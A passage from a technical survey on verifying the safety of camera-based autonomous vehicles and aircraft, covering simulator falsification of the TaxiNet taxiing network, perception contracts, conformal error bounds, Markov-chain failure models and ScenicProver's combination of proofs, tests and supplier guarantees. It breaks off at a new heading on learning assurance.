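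The 2019 journal version adds a second braking system, in a driving simulator with a cow as the obstacle. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 road pictures and tested it on another 200, where it was 95% accurate. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misses and an isolated one. Most of the missed pictures led to a collision in the simulator. This study did not use the two simplified systems, so it tests the search for misclassifications but not the region of uncertainty.

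The region can leave out failures, partly because Dreossi and colleagues estimate its borders by sampling. The method also assumes that perception that is always wrong is the worst case. This is plausible for a brake whose network either detects the car or misses it, but not for every system. In the TaxiNet model, a network that always output "left third, pointing right" would be wrong at every step, yet the aircraft would go straight down the middle. If the network first caused one mistaken left turn and then output that estimate, the aircraft would leave the taxiway. A search that excluded this start because constant errors were harmless would miss the failure.

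### VerifAI and TaxiNet in a flight simulator

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of search into a general toolkit. The user supplies a simulator, a requirement on the whole system and a description of possible scenes. The description is written in Scenic, a programming language that lets the user give each feature of a scene a range or a probability distribution. VerifAI picks scenes, runs the simulator and scores the results. Some of its search methods choose scenes in advance, while others use earlier scores to guide the search towards failures.

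In one test, a simulated car had to steer round a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The network failed to detect the orange cones when the vehicle behind them was also orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Nobody had to specify what a cone looks like, because the requirement concerned only the car's distance from the cones and how it changed lanes.

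In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied VerifAI to TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers in advance which pictures it had used for training. The requirement was stricter than in the later study by Păsăreanu and colleagues. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The search varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

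TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

The scene descriptions also helped explain the errors. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the pictures were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow began to appear in the pictures shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

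They retrained the network on pictures from the same scene descriptions, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| retrained with more scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

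The version with extra scenes near the crossing did better there but worse on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers took the network that had reached 82% and trained it on additional pictures of the crossing. Its success rate fell to 73%. Developers can use counterexamples to find where a network fails, but adding them to the training data can create new failures elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for use.

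### What finding no failure leaves open

If 4,000 independent, random runs had found no failures, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 4,000. That bound would hold for scenes drawn with the same probabilities in the same simulator. It would not rule out a rare combination that always leads to failure. A search that moves towards likely failures finds such combinations faster, but its runs are not a random sample, so this calculation does not apply.

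A search also covers only the features somebody chose to vary. VerifAI found the problem with the orange vehicle because colour was one of those features. If the colour had stayed fixed at blue, the same number of runs would have missed it.

The simulator can also be wrong. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured this with a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy at a test track in California. The car turned right at a junction while the pedestrian stepped out, hesitated and walked on. The researchers first ran 1,294 versions of this scenario in a detailed simulation of the track. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. They then ran seven of these versions on the real track, for a total of 23 runs.

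The simulation had predicted that eight of the drives would be unsafe. Five were, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. It had predicted that another 15 would be safe, and 14 were. In the remaining drive, the centres of the car and the dummy came within 1.94 metres of each other, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. Repeated drives of the same version also differed widely, and in one case the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres.

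Simulation was thus a good way to choose track tests, since failures were far more common among the drives it had marked as unsafe. However, the researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. They attributed one of the six unsafe drives to perception, one to predicting the pedestrian's path and four to planning. A search that varied only the perception module's errors would have missed most of these.

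### A coarse model covered fully, or a detailed one sampled

Both methods begin with the system's requirement and treat the network as a black box, but they give different kinds of evidence.

| | Weakest assumption | Compositional falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and dynamics | a finite model with simplified motion | a simulator, which may include code that nobody has modelled |
| Perception | any estimate at any step | perfect, always wrong, then the real network |
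| Coverage | every sequence of estimates in the model | the runs that the search tries |
| Result | a requirement for any network in that position | failures of one particular network |
| Remaining gap | whether the real network meets the requirement, and whether the model fits the real vehicle | failures in untried runs, and differences between simulator and reality |

The finite model for TaxiNet contains no shadows, clouds or crossing runways. It does not need them because it allows for every wrong estimate, whatever the cause, but it cannot be used to predict which wrong estimates will occur. Simulated flights showed that shadows and crossing runways cause wrong estimates, but 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each cannot rule out other causes.

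Dreossi and colleagues suggest that turning falsification into verification would require a tool that proves the two simplified systems safe, rather than sampling them in simulation, and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Covering that region again raises the problem of checking the network on every relevant picture. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) takes a more gradual approach, with a tool that combines tests of some components with formal proofs about others.

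Local specifications could also reduce the computation the search needs. They identify which estimates are dangerous from each true position, so developers could generate pictures of that position and look for those estimates directly. They would then need the full simulation only to confirm that a dangerous estimate takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

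## Replacing the module with a model of its errors

The weakest assumption in the previous section allows any estimate at any time, because the calculation leaves out the network. Engineers can instead run the network on many examples whose true states they know, compare its estimates with those states, and build a small model of the errors. This model replaces the camera and network, so a verifier can analyse the whole loop. Some error models give a set of possible estimates for each true state, and others give each estimate a probability.

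### Sets of possible estimates

A perception contract is a function M that gives a set of estimates M(x) for each true state x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require it to meet two conditions:

- conformance: in every state x and every environment e that the contract covers, the module's actual output lies in M(x);
- correctness: the system stays in its safe set whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

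Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

Take an invented vehicle whose sideways position x must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller receives an estimate y and moves the vehicle back by half of it, while wind adds a drift d of at most 0.2 in either direction:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\,y + d,\qquad |d|\le 0.2$$

If the estimate errs by e, then y = x + e and the next position is 0.5x − 0.5e + d. Its distance from the centre is at most 0.5 + 0.5|e| + 0.2, which is no more than 1 when |e| is at most 0.6. So the contract M(x) = [x − 0.6, x + 0.6] meets the correctness condition. In the worst case, the vehicle is at x = 1 and the estimate is 0.4. The controller moves the vehicle back by 0.2, the wind pushes it out by 0.2, and it stays on the edge.

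The limit of 0.6 matters only near the edges; at x = 0, an error of 1.6 is safe. The largest sets that keep the vehicle safe are [2x − 1.6, 2x + 1.6], and they serve as the weakest assumption for this loop. A contract that varies with x can therefore accept networks that a single error limit would reject.

The order of events makes this reasoning valid, although it looks circular, like the argument about the lane camera in the first section. If the vehicle starts in the safe range, its first estimate is within 0.6 of the truth, so the vehicle is still in the safe range one step later, and the same reasoning then applies to the next step.

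*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) traces the idea to Hsieh and colleagues (2022) and to *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). Both groups built contracts automatically from data and used them to verify camera-based lane-keeping systems. Hsieh and colleagues proved correctness by analysing the control program, but they could only test on data whether the perception software conformed to its contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) attributes this limit to the complicated ways in which the software depends on its surroundings.

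### Removing conditions until the contract holds

The lane-keeping systems had only three state variables, and the researchers fixed the range of environments in advance. Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft landing and used an algorithm to determine which environments the contract could cover.

The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the runway. A neural network finds known runway points in each camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The researchers varied the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun.

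The algorithm samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception software on them, and fits M(x) as a ball. One regression sets the centre of the ball, and another sets a radius large enough for the ball to contain a chosen share of the outputs. A second program computes every position the aircraft could reach if all its estimates stay in these balls. If some of those positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the errors are large, and fits a new contract. It stops when the aircraft provably stays in the boxes, or when it finds a group of starting positions from which the aircraft must leave them.

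Li and colleagues also tested a drone that flies through a series of gates, with fog and darkness as the varying conditions.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Rounds of removing conditions | 12 | 23 |
| Required share of outputs inside M | 90% | 70% |
| Measured share of outputs inside M | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 safe | 20 of 20 safe |
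| Simulated runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

Knowing which conditions were removed can be useful in itself. The landing algorithm mostly rejected very dim and very bright light, but it also rejected some conditions of nearly normal brightness in which sun glare hid the runway points. With the sun at the same angle but dimmer ambient light, the sunlight helped and the perception software worked. For a different range of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from there failed.

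In both cases the correctness condition is proved and the conformance condition is only statistical. To decide how many samples to take, the algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured share can lie from the true one. With p̂ for the measured share of outputs inside M, p for the true share and n for the number of samples,

$$p \;\ge\; \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

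For the landing, 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1% give a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. The algorithm fits M to the same samples, so a fresh set is a fairer test. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of the outputs were inside M.

The proof assumes that every output lies in M, so even 98.6% falls well short. About 410 of the 30,000 outputs in those landings were outside M, an average of 14 per landing. Unless nearly all of them came from a few landings, this assumption was false in most of the landings. The aircraft landed safely anyway, probably because an isolated large error moves it very little. The safe landings are encouraging evidence about the aircraft, but the proof does not explain them.

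### Contracts in reverse

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle in operation does not know. To use the contract on board, engineers reverse it and ask which true states could have produced the current estimate:

$$M^{-1}(y)=\{x : y\in M(x)\}$$

In the invented example, an estimate of 0.3 means that the vehicle is somewhere between −0.3 and 0.9.

Sun and colleagues trained a small network to produce such sets directly for a real quadcopter that has to land on a pad. The quadcopter's vision software estimates where the pad is, and the small network returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad. It also penalises large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help the quadcopter land. If the ellipsoid fits inside a target box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres,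 the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed inside the target box in all 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 when the researchers made it treat every estimate as correct.

The ellipsoids missed the pad in only 0.19% of measurements. Most of the error in the estimates came from a short delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When the researchers lengthened the delay by changing the size of the camera's buffer, the miss rate rose in steps to 11.05%. Changing this one software setting was enough to make the contract unreliable, even with the same quadcopter, pad and room.

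Miao and colleagues use reversed contracts to correct a car's perception while it drives. They simulated a cruise control system that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, using two standard networks. A third network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, returns a set of states the car might be in. The correction picks the riskiest state in this set, for example the one in which the car ahead is closest, and the controller acts as if it were the true state.

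The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With the two networks, the car was safe in the nine combinations with clear skies and unsafe in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the predicted set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

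Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking meets the second requirement, because a car that brakes hard enough for a near obstacle also avoids a far one, but steering may not. In the invented example, suppose the vehicle is at −0.6 and the estimate is 0, so the true position could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. Both ends are equally risky, so the correction could pick 0.6. The controller would then move the vehicle to −0.9, and the wind could push it to −1.1. Without the correction, it would have gone no further than −0.8. A rule for choosing the riskiest state therefore needs its own check when there are dangers on opposite sides.

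### Error bounds for a whole run

The share of outputs that conform to a contract does not give the probability that a run is safe, because a run contains many outputs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on a future one, can give that probability if engineers apply it to whole runs. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, record the largest error in each of m test runs. They sort these m numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position k as the bound q:

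$$q=S_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The largest error in the next run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 test runs and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. The bound holds because, if we rank the next run with the other 99 by largest error, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. For the invented vehicle, a q of 0.55 would be below the tolerable 0.6, and the next run would be safe with probability at least 95%.

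The new run is equally likely to take any place only if the runs are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. Separate runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments within one run are not, because in a closed loop each error moves the vehicle and so affects the camera's next image. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround. It computes a separate bound for each time step and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 100 steps and α = 5%, each step gets 0.05%. The formula for k then needs at least 1,999 test runs to produce a bound, while the method that uses the largest error of each run needs 19. Jahanshahi and Chen's bound also allows errors within a run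 to depend on one another in any way, since it counts the whole run as one observation.

To use the bound, Jahanshahi and Chen in effect enlarge every obstacle by q, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between measurements, and adjust the vehicle's commands to avoid the enlarged obstacles. They assume that the test runs come from the same closed loop as later runs, which is easy to violate. If engineers change the controller because of the q they measured, the vehicle will visit different states and see different scenes, so they will need new test runs.

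The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 5% of a vehicle's runs take place at night, and the error exceeds q in all of those runs but no others, a bound with α = 5% is still correct.

A single bound can be needlessly wide when errors are large in only some states, for example at high speed, where images blur. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound, while keeping the overall probability for the whole run. They use these bounds in reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach, and report much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method whose bounds varied with time. They tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. However, a set of possible states may spread over several regions, and the analysis must then follow a separate branch for each. Their algorithm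 merges similar branches to limit their number, which loses some precision.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

A set of possible estimates does not show how often each one occurs. If the network sometimes makes an error that the system cannot tolerate, as TaxiNet does, engineers need probabilities to measure the risk.

For the taxiing aircraft, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* starts from a confusion matrix, a table developers routinely make to count how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. The counts below are for the aircraft's heading.

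| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet gives the correct heading with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%, and wrongly estimates "left" with probability 30.4%. A second table does the same for the distance from the centreline, which this study divides into five ranges.

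With α(s, ŝ) for the probability of estimate ŝ in true state s, g for the controller and f for the dynamics, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

$$P(s,s')=\sum_{\hat s}\alpha(s,\hat s)\,\big[\,f(s,g(\hat s))=s'\,\big]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up all the estimates that lead to the same next state. For an aircraft on the centreline that points straight ahead, the two tables together imply that it goes straight with probability 61%, turns right with probability 27% and turns left with probability 12%. All the turns are mistakes, but the controller can usually correct them at the next step.

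These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the chance that the chain ever reaches a failure state. The published figures imply that within three moves the aircraft has a 1.7% chance of exceeding the 35-degree heading limit and a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway. The study also modelled a check on the network's neurons that rejects 17.9% of the pictures as unreliable and has the camera take another. This lowers the two probabilities to about 0.8% and 0.4%. PRISM analysed 30 time steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

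The entries in the tables are estimates from a limited number of pictures, so the researchers used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure. Within two hours, the tool could analyze at most three moves, and only when they left out every error that never occurred in the data, such as estimating "right" when the aircraft points left. The data included 2,101 pictures of an aircraft pointing left, so the true rate of this error could still be about 0.14%. Including the unseen errors in a shorter analysis barely changed the intervals.

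### Errors that come in runs

The tables give the rate of each error but do not record whether errors follow one another. Take again the detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses ten given frames in a row is

$$0.01^{10}=10^{-20}$$

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, perhaps because the pedestrian is standing in shadow. The probability becomes

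$$0.01\times 0.9^{9}\approx 0.0039$$

or about 0.4%. The overall miss rate is 1% in both cases, so the confusion matrix is identical. At ten frames a second, the second detector is blind for a full second or longer about 14 times in every hour with a pedestrian in view. The first would take hundreds of billions of years to do so once.

The TaxiNet study acknowledges that it assumes independent pictures from a fixed distribution, and its model of the neuron check relies on the same assumption. The aircraft aborts after ten rejected pictures in a row, which would almost never happen at a rejection rate of 17.9% if rejections were independent. But consecutive pictures will usually contain the same glare or shadow, so real rejections would tend to cluster, and the aircraft would abort more often than the model predicts.

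Set-valued contracts do not have this weakness, because their proofs allow for the worst permitted estimate at every step. Markov chains can also represent repeated errors if engineers include the cause in the model's state. Watson and colleagues did this with lighting by splitting TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones, making a separate table for each, and keeping the lighting fixed for 20 steps at a time. The next table gives the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%.

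| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses one table for all the pictures, as the earlier study did. Its figure is ten times the true figure for an aircraft that taxis in bright light, and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark. Using one table assumes that the light at the airport changes at random from one moment to the next.

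For routes with an unknown sequence of conditions, Watson and colleagues derive a rule. If the aircraft fails in any one 20-step stretch with probability at most ε, and finishes each stretch in a condition from which the same limit applies again, then it fails in k stretches with probability at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

In bright light they could prove this with ε = 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark they needed ε = 30.6%, which raises that bound to 97%, too high to be useful. They note that their model of the aircraft is simplified and caution against taking its probabilities literally.

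Within each stretch, the model still draws errors independently. But the aircraft's own shadow, which caused failures in the flight simulator, stays in view for many pictures. A single table for all bright pictures combines pictures with and without the shadow, so it has the same fault on a smaller scale. Engineers could make a separate table for shadows, but only after someone notices that shadows matter, and each new condition divides the data further. They could also measure from video how often one error follows another, and add the previous error to the model's state.

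### Checking the model in a new environment

The tables can also become wrong because conditions change after engineers have measured them. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine the proof about a system with a test of whether the proof's error model still applies. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each probability in the table with a confidence interval calculated from the data.
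2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of a safe run, for any values within those intervals.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

The result is a probability about another probability. For example, one might be 70% confident that at least 69% of runs in the new environment will be safe. If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops and the 69% becomes meaningless. For the third step, Peper and colleagues start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, update this distribution with the new data, draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution, and count how many fall within the intervals.

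They tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The proved lower bound on the probability of success from the starting point was 69%, but the agent succeeded in every test run, so the bound was conservative. In four tests in an unchanged environment, the confidence that the error model applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates had a large constant bias, the confidence was 0.0000, and the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs. Any threshold between 0 and 65% separates the two groups. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether those environments should count as changed, but a developer is more likely to need help with such cases than with large biases that cause frequent failures.

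The confidence figure is also weaker than it looks. Each state has its own value, and Peper and colleagues report the median because states with little data would otherwise lower the result. Up to half of the states may therefore fit worse than the figure suggests, and a vehicle could spend most of its time in them. The published algorithm adjusts the intervals in the first step for the number of possible estimates in each state but not for the number of states, so the stated 95% appears to hold for each of the agent's 576 states separately and not for the whole table at once.

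Using intervals for the error rates does little to account for repeated errors, because Peper and colleagues also draw the environment afresh at every step. If a detector misses 100 pedestrians in 10,000 frames, a 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Even at the top of that interval, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the 0.4% for the detector whose misses come in runs.

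## Combining proofs, tests and supplier guarantees

A developer may have a proof about the controller, a measured error rate for the camera network and a supplier's datasheet for the radar. None of them gives the probability that the whole vehicle is safe. ScenicProver, a tool that Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025, combines such different kinds of evidence into one figure. Users describe the environment in Scenic, the scene-description language used in the flight-simulator tests of TaxiNet, and write a contract for each module.

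### What a bound means

ScenicProver reduces all evidence about a contract to two numbers. The first, p, is a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The second, c, is the confidence in that bound. If V is the procedure that outputs the bound and P is the true probability, V is sound when

$$\Pr\,[\,V\le P\,]\;\ge\;c$$

If engineers repeated the procedure many times, at least a share c of its bounds would be correct. With a bound of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, up to one run in a hundred may break the contract even if the bound is correct, and the procedure may give a wrong bound up to once in a thousand uses.

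ScenicProver accepts three types of evidence:

- tests, in which it draws random scenes, simulates them and counts the runs that satisfy the contract;
- proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, which give p = 1 because the contract then holds in every run;
- assumptions, for which the user enters p and c on the strength of something outside the tool, such as a supplier's guarantee.

The test bound is easiest to calculate when no run fails. If a run succeeds with probability p, then n runs in a row all succeed with probability pⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this falls to 1 − c:

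$$p=(1-c)^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 clean runs at 99.9% confidence, p is 0.001 to the power 1/1,000, or 0.9931. When some runs fail, ScenicProver uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method that extends the same reasoning. ScenicProver fixes the number of runs in advance because stopping as soon as the results look good can make the bound too high.

Errors that cluster within a run make a confusion matrix misleading, but they do not invalidate this bound, because each test covers a whole run. Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates, though. In the interviews described earlier, Swedish car engineers mentioned a goal of one collision in a billion hours. To support that goal at this confidence, a developer would need about 6.9 billion one-hour runs without a collision.

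### How the doubts add up

Suppose one module satisfies its contract with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and another with probability at least p₂ at confidence c₂. Both contracts then hold in the same run with probability at least

$$p_1+p_2-1\quad\text{at confidence}\quad c_1c_2$$

In the worst case, the two modules never fail in the same run, so their failure probabilities add. The rule allows for this case, so it does not require the modules to fail independently. The next table applies the rule to modules that each have a bound of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence.

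| Number of modules | Bound for the system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 90.5% |

With a hundred such modules, the rule gives no information about the system. Testing every module separately can therefore take many more runs than testing the whole system. About 690 clean runs of a whole system give a bound of 0.99. To get the same bound from ten modules, each needs a bound of 0.999, which takes about 6,900 clean runs per module. A proof for one module does not lower the combined bound, since combining p₁ = 1 with p₂ leaves p₂ unchanged.

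ScenicProver has several contract operators. Composition joins the contracts of different modules, while conjunction and strong merge join contracts for the same module. Conjunction keeps both guarantees, each under its own assumption, whereas strong merge gives both guarantees only when both assumptions hold. Conjunction and strong merge both use the rule above. Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one without reducing assurance, because every run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one.

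An existing program called Pacti computes most of these operations. Where it cannot establish a refinement, the user can supply a Lean proof.

### Proving the known conditions and testing the rest

Vin and colleagues add a new operator, weak merge, for a module that engineers understand well in some conditions and poorly in others. If one contract assumes sunny weather and the other rain, the merged contract covers both. It guarantees only that one of the two guarantees holds, so it is most useful when the two are the same. Let A₁ be the assumption of the first contract, p₁ the bound when A₁ holds and p₂ the bound for the second contract when A₁ does not. The combined bound is

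$$p_1\Pr(A_1)+p_2\,\big(1-\Pr(A_1)\big)$$

If the first contract is proved, p₁ is 1 and only the remaining conditions need tests. Engineers rarely know the exact probability of A₁, so the practical version estimates it during testing. ScenicProver draws scenes at random and checks whether each one meets A₁. It counts those that do as successes without simulating them, simulates the rest, and calculates the bound from the combined results.

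This saves time only if the tool can check A₁ at the start of a run. It can do this if the weather stays the same throughout. If the weather could change during the run, the tool would have to simulate the run to find out whether the proof applied.

### The emergency brake and the drone

The first case study is an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. A filter passes on the middle of the three readings. The radar's supplier guarantees an accurate distance when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's supplier guarantees one in suitable weather. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle reading is also accurate, whatever the camera reports.

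These conditions covered 35% of the scenes. Vin and colleagues simulated the other 65% for eight hours and compared the result with eight hours of plain testing over all scenes. They proved in Lean that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car by a stated amount with 99% probability.

| Lower bound | Plain testing | With supplier guarantees |
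|---|---|---|
| Accurate distance | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Effective braking, assumed | 99% | 99% |
| Whole car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the combination rule. The bounds for distance and braking each have a confidence of 99.9%, so the confidence for the whole car is 99.8%. The assumed figure for the brakes by itself lowers both results by one percentage point.

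In the second case study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but move closer to either whenever it is far away. It estimates its position by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which tracks features on the ground. The assumed guarantees are that the satellite position is accurate to 0.3 metres when reception is good, and that the visual estimate is equally accurate in horizontal wind of up to 6 metres a second. The study also assumes a limit on how far the drone's movements can depart from its commands in moderate wind. All these conditions held in 53% of the scenes.

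Plain testing completed 1,752 runs in eight hours without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success, at 99.9% confidence. The split method completed 1,738 runs without a failure in the 47% of scenes outside the proved conditions. It also counted 1,980 scenes from the proved conditions as successes, which brought the total to 3,718 and raised the bound to 99.81%.

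Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time. For the similarly complex drone case, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so users do not have to trust the agent, but they still have to make sure the contracts express what they want.

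### What the figures depend on

The brake's test results are inconsistent. In the plain test, the distance was inaccurate in 220 of 3,594 valid runs. If the proved conditions never fail, all these failures came from the other 65% of scenes, which would put the failure rate there at about 9.4%. In the split test, the failure rate in those conditions was 5.4% (197 of 3,643 runs). Both tests used the same scenario file, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors break the suppliers' guarantees, or the two tests differed in some unrecorded way. Vin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

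The second test had a higher success rate than the first, which affects the main comparison. A proof about some of the scenes can only narrow the margin between the measured success rate and the bound below it; it cannot make the brake safer. That margin shrank from 1.33 to 0.84 percentage points, which explains about half a point of the three-point improvement. The rest comes from the higher success rate. The same doubt applies to the claim that the split method achieved more in 15 minutes than plain testing did in eight hours. The drone results do not have this problem, because neither drone test produced a failure.

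Neither case study runs a perception network. The brake's simulated camera returns the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's position estimates are also true positions with errors added. A real network, however, might repeatedly miss the same car in the same shadow. ScenicProver could include such a network in its tests, but not yet in its proofs, which cover loop-free code made of arithmetic and a few simple functions. Vin and colleagues plan to add methods for analysing networks.

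In the proved conditions, the result also depends entirely on the guarantees that Vin and colleagues assumed for the sensors and the drone's movements. If one of the drone's guarantees were false in 1% of the scenes under those conditions, and the drone failed each time, its overall failure probability would be at least 0.53%, nearly three times the certified maximum of 0.19%. The split method would not detect this, because it never simulates those scenes. Users can assign a guarantee a probability below 1, but they need a basis for choosing that probability.

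The shares of 35% and 53% come from the scenario descriptions, so they depend on how often somebody chose to include rain or poor reception. An operator in a windy region would spend less time in the proved conditions. In the conditions that needed tests, the drone's bound was 99.60%, slightly lower than the bound from plain testing on all scenes together.

Multiplying c₁ by c₂ also requires the errors in different pieces of evidence to be independent. They may not be, since ScenicProver can use the same simulated runs as evidence for several contracts. Without independence, the combined confidence is still at least c₁ + c₂ − 1. For two bounds at 99.9%, that is 99.8%, almost the same as the product.

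The gap between simulation and reality is a larger problem. Vin and colleagues state that their test bounds are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap to future work. The Californian track tests described earlier show how much the gap can matter.

### Why tracing fails for learned weights

ScenicProver prints its result as a tree, with the system's contract at the top and the supporting tests, proofs and assumptions below it. The tree is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. Aviation authorities also have to combine evidence when they certify an aircraft, but they have relied heavily on a form of evidence that cannot be produced for learned modules.

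The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, expects developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If a brake must act within 15 metres of an obstacle, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 15. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements to find lines that serve none and may cause unintended behaviour.

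*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explains why this fails for a network. Training produces numerical weights that people cannot interpret, so a reviewer cannot link a requirement to particular weights or find weights that serve no requirement.

Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, also loses its value for neural networks. If engineers test a hand-written braking module only with distant obstacles, the line that applies the brakes never runs, and the coverage report shows the omission. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single picture can produce 100% coverage.

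The requirement at the other end of the trace may also be incomplete, which is the problem of missing specifications from earlier sections. Developers of conventional systems derive detailed requirements from general ones, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully in this way.

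### Learning assurance

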